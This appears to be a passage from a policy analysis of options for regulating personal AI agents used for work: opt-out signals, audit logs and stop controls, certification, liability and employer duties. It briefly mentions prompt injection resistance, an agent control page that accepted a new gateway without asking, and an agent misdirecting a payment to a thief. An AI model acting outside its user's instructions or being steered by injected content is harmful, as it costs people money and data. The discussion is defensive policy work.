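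The risk to competition comes from whoever sets the signal. Microsoft turned on Do Not Track during the express setup of Internet Explorer 10. In September 2012 Roy Fielding, who co-edited the specification, changed Apache, a widely used web server program, so that it ignored the signal from that browser. Apache disabled the change a month later, and Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. A signal meant to express someone's decision loses force once a third party makes the decision for them. Agent makers could make the same argument if a mail provider turned on "no agents" for all its business customers.

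A mail provider might also exempt its own assistant. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it introduced its tracking prompt, partly because the rules burdened other companies' apps more than Apple's own. The CMA also worries about lock-in with agents, and favours open standards for permissions and logging. A fair rule on the employer's signal would need at least two conditions. First, only the organisation that holds the account could turn the signal on, which would prevent Amazon from putting it on a shopper's account. Second, the signal would apply equally to the provider's own agent.

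Even within a company, the signal shouldn't cover everything, because some of what is behind a work login belongs to the worker. A clerk who wants an agent to check three years of payslips for missing overtime has a better claim to decide than the employer, which may not want them checked.

### Logs and a stop button

Official bodies agree more about logs than about any other possible requirement. The CMA wants "strong audit logs", China's opinions call for verifiable and traceable behaviour in key uses, and Booth and colleagues asked how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and tie each action to a person's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logs that would let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of events behind a failure. It adds that AIUC-1, a private certification standard for agents, already requires such logs.

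Regulators could require the makers of consumer agents to give users a record of what the agent did, perhaps a page that lists which accounts it opened, which messages it read and what it changed. Most people would probably not look at it until something went wrong. But if a clerk's agent paid a thief, the firm would have only a short time to ask its bank to recall the money, and would need to know which invoice the agent had used and where the account number came from. The page would also help the firm work out whose personal data the agent had read, which it must know to decide whether to report a breach.

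IMDA advises organisations to plan how they would take a faulty agent offline. For the clerk, a useful stop button would need to end the agent's current task, cancel its scheduled ones and revoke every token it holds, not just close a window. Revoking tokens is feasible for OAuth grants, because a 2013 standard lets an app ask a service to cancel its token. If the agent signed in with a password, the clerk would have to change that password.

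The strongest objection is that a complete log of a personal agent also records its owner's private life. It could contain the partner's medical questions as well as the invoices, and an American employer could require employees to disclose it as a condition of working from home. Microsoft states as a principle that administrators should have no more access to an agent than its owner has. Regulators could go further and require an export limited to one account's entries, so that the clerk could show the firm what happened in its mailbox and nothing else.

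### Certification and liability

Security rules for connected devices are the best precedent for certification. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, largely by trying about sixty common factory logins. The UK's product security rules address this weakness by banning shared default passwords. They also require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report flaws rose from about a tenth in 2018 to about a third in 2024. The sample was worldwide, so British law can explain only part of the rise, and the figure doesn't measure how many devices attackers take over.

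Rules like these work best on features an inspector can check with a yes or no. Several of OpenClaw's early faults could be checked this way, such as a control page that accepted a new gateway address without asking the user. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to check because it is a rate, and it changes whenever the maker updates the model, so a certificate issued in March could be out of date by June. China's opinions reserve the heavier measures, including filing, testing and product recalls, for sensitive sectors. Office work is subject to self-assessment, reporting and platform rules, so the clerk's agent would face the lighter measures.

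Liability removes the need for advance testing, since the maker pays for any damage its agent does. The CMA's finance example includes liability if an agent acts outside its customer's instructions. According to *AI Identity*, no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, although general product and negligence law still applies.

Liability might change a maker's behaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent misdirects one payment in 50,000 and the average loss is $8,000, so the expected loss is 16 cents per invoice. A clerk who enters 30 invoices a week for 50 weeks would cost the maker $240 a year, the full price of a $20-a-month subscription. The maker would have to make payments much safer, raise the price, or exclude business payments from personal plans. The clerk's firm would be happy with any of these, but a self-employed plumber who relies on the same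 $20 agent for invoices would not be. A small maker might also find no insurer willing to cover it.

A strict rule would also have to account for a firm's own carelessness. If the wholesale firm lets one person both change a supplier's bank details and release the money, the agent's maker could fairly object to paying the whole loss.

### Making the employer supply the tools

The last option regulates employers rather than agent makers. In sensitive sectors such as health, finance or energy, the law would require work to take place on managed devices, or require the employer to supply an approved agent and keep others out of its accounts. China's opinions come closest to this because they let regulators decide which uses of agents are permissible in such sectors. Western authorities have so far offered advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*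 (2026), which several countries' cyber agencies wrote together, is guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry and imposes no duty.

This option wouldn't protect the clerk, because a small wholesaler isn't in a sensitive sector. Yet the clerk can send the firm's money to a thief as easily as a hospital's accounts department can. A duty based on the task would fit the danger better. It might apply to anyone who can release payments or open patient records, whatever the employer's business.

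A duty to provide equipment also needs a limit on which devices can sign in, as the American bankers who texted from private phones showed.

Cost is the main objection. At $200 a year for each laptop, a care agency with 60 part-time staff would pay $12,000 a year, mostly for people who look up a rota and record a visit. Some employers would end home working instead, and the clerk would lose those two days at home. A list of approved agents would be cheaper, but somebody would have to approve them, and the companies with enough staff to get through an approval process already dominate the market.

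### Two hard cases

Each option works differently when the agent is an open-source program with a model running on the laptop, or when the worker wants the agent and hides it.

| Option | Open-source agent with a local model | Worker who hides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Protects people who keep the official settings; anyone can change them | Little effect, because the worker turns the feature on |
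| "No agents" signal | Works if the developers include the check and nobody removes it | Stops a mainstream agent in the work account, but not one reading a forwarded copy |
| Identification | The request can look like a person's | Reveals a mainstream agent to the service |
| Logs and stop control | The owner can delete the log; stopping is easy for someone at the machine | The record exists, but the worker or the maker holds it |
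| Certification and liability | Reaches a company that sells a packaged version, but hardly a volunteer developer | Works as usual, because the maker's duty doesn't depend on what the employer knows |
| Employer's duty | Keeps work off the laptop if other machines can't sign in | Removes some reasons to hide; copying and photographs remain possible |

When someone runs an open-source agent on a local model, there is no agent maker to regulate, but regulators could still act on the sites that distribute the software. They could require the companies that run the main code-sharing sites and add-on marketplaces to offer the safer version first. This would help ordinary users, who rarely look for an altered copy. It would not stop programmers from using one, and they are the people most likely to run such an agent and to have access to a company's servers.

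Only limits at the other end work without the program's cooperation, such as sign-in rules and a second person's approval of new bank details.

How workers who hide an agent would respond to a "no agents" signal depends on why they hide it. Someone who fears a reprimand and has never seen a clear rule would probably stop if the agent refused and explained why, so the signal would work partly as a notice, delivered when the worker is about to break the rule. A more determined worker would switch to a program that ignores the signal, which would probably be less safe than the one they gave up. Some Italians turned to tools for evading blocks within days of losing access to ChatGPT in 2023, and workers with deadlines may have a stronger motive to do the same.

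Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring any employer that uses the signal to refuse personal agents to offer another way to get the work done, such as an approved agent or a named person who handles requests. Large companies could do this easily. A firm of a dozen people might only have the owner answer emails, but the clerk would at least have somebody to ask before processing the next pile of invoices.
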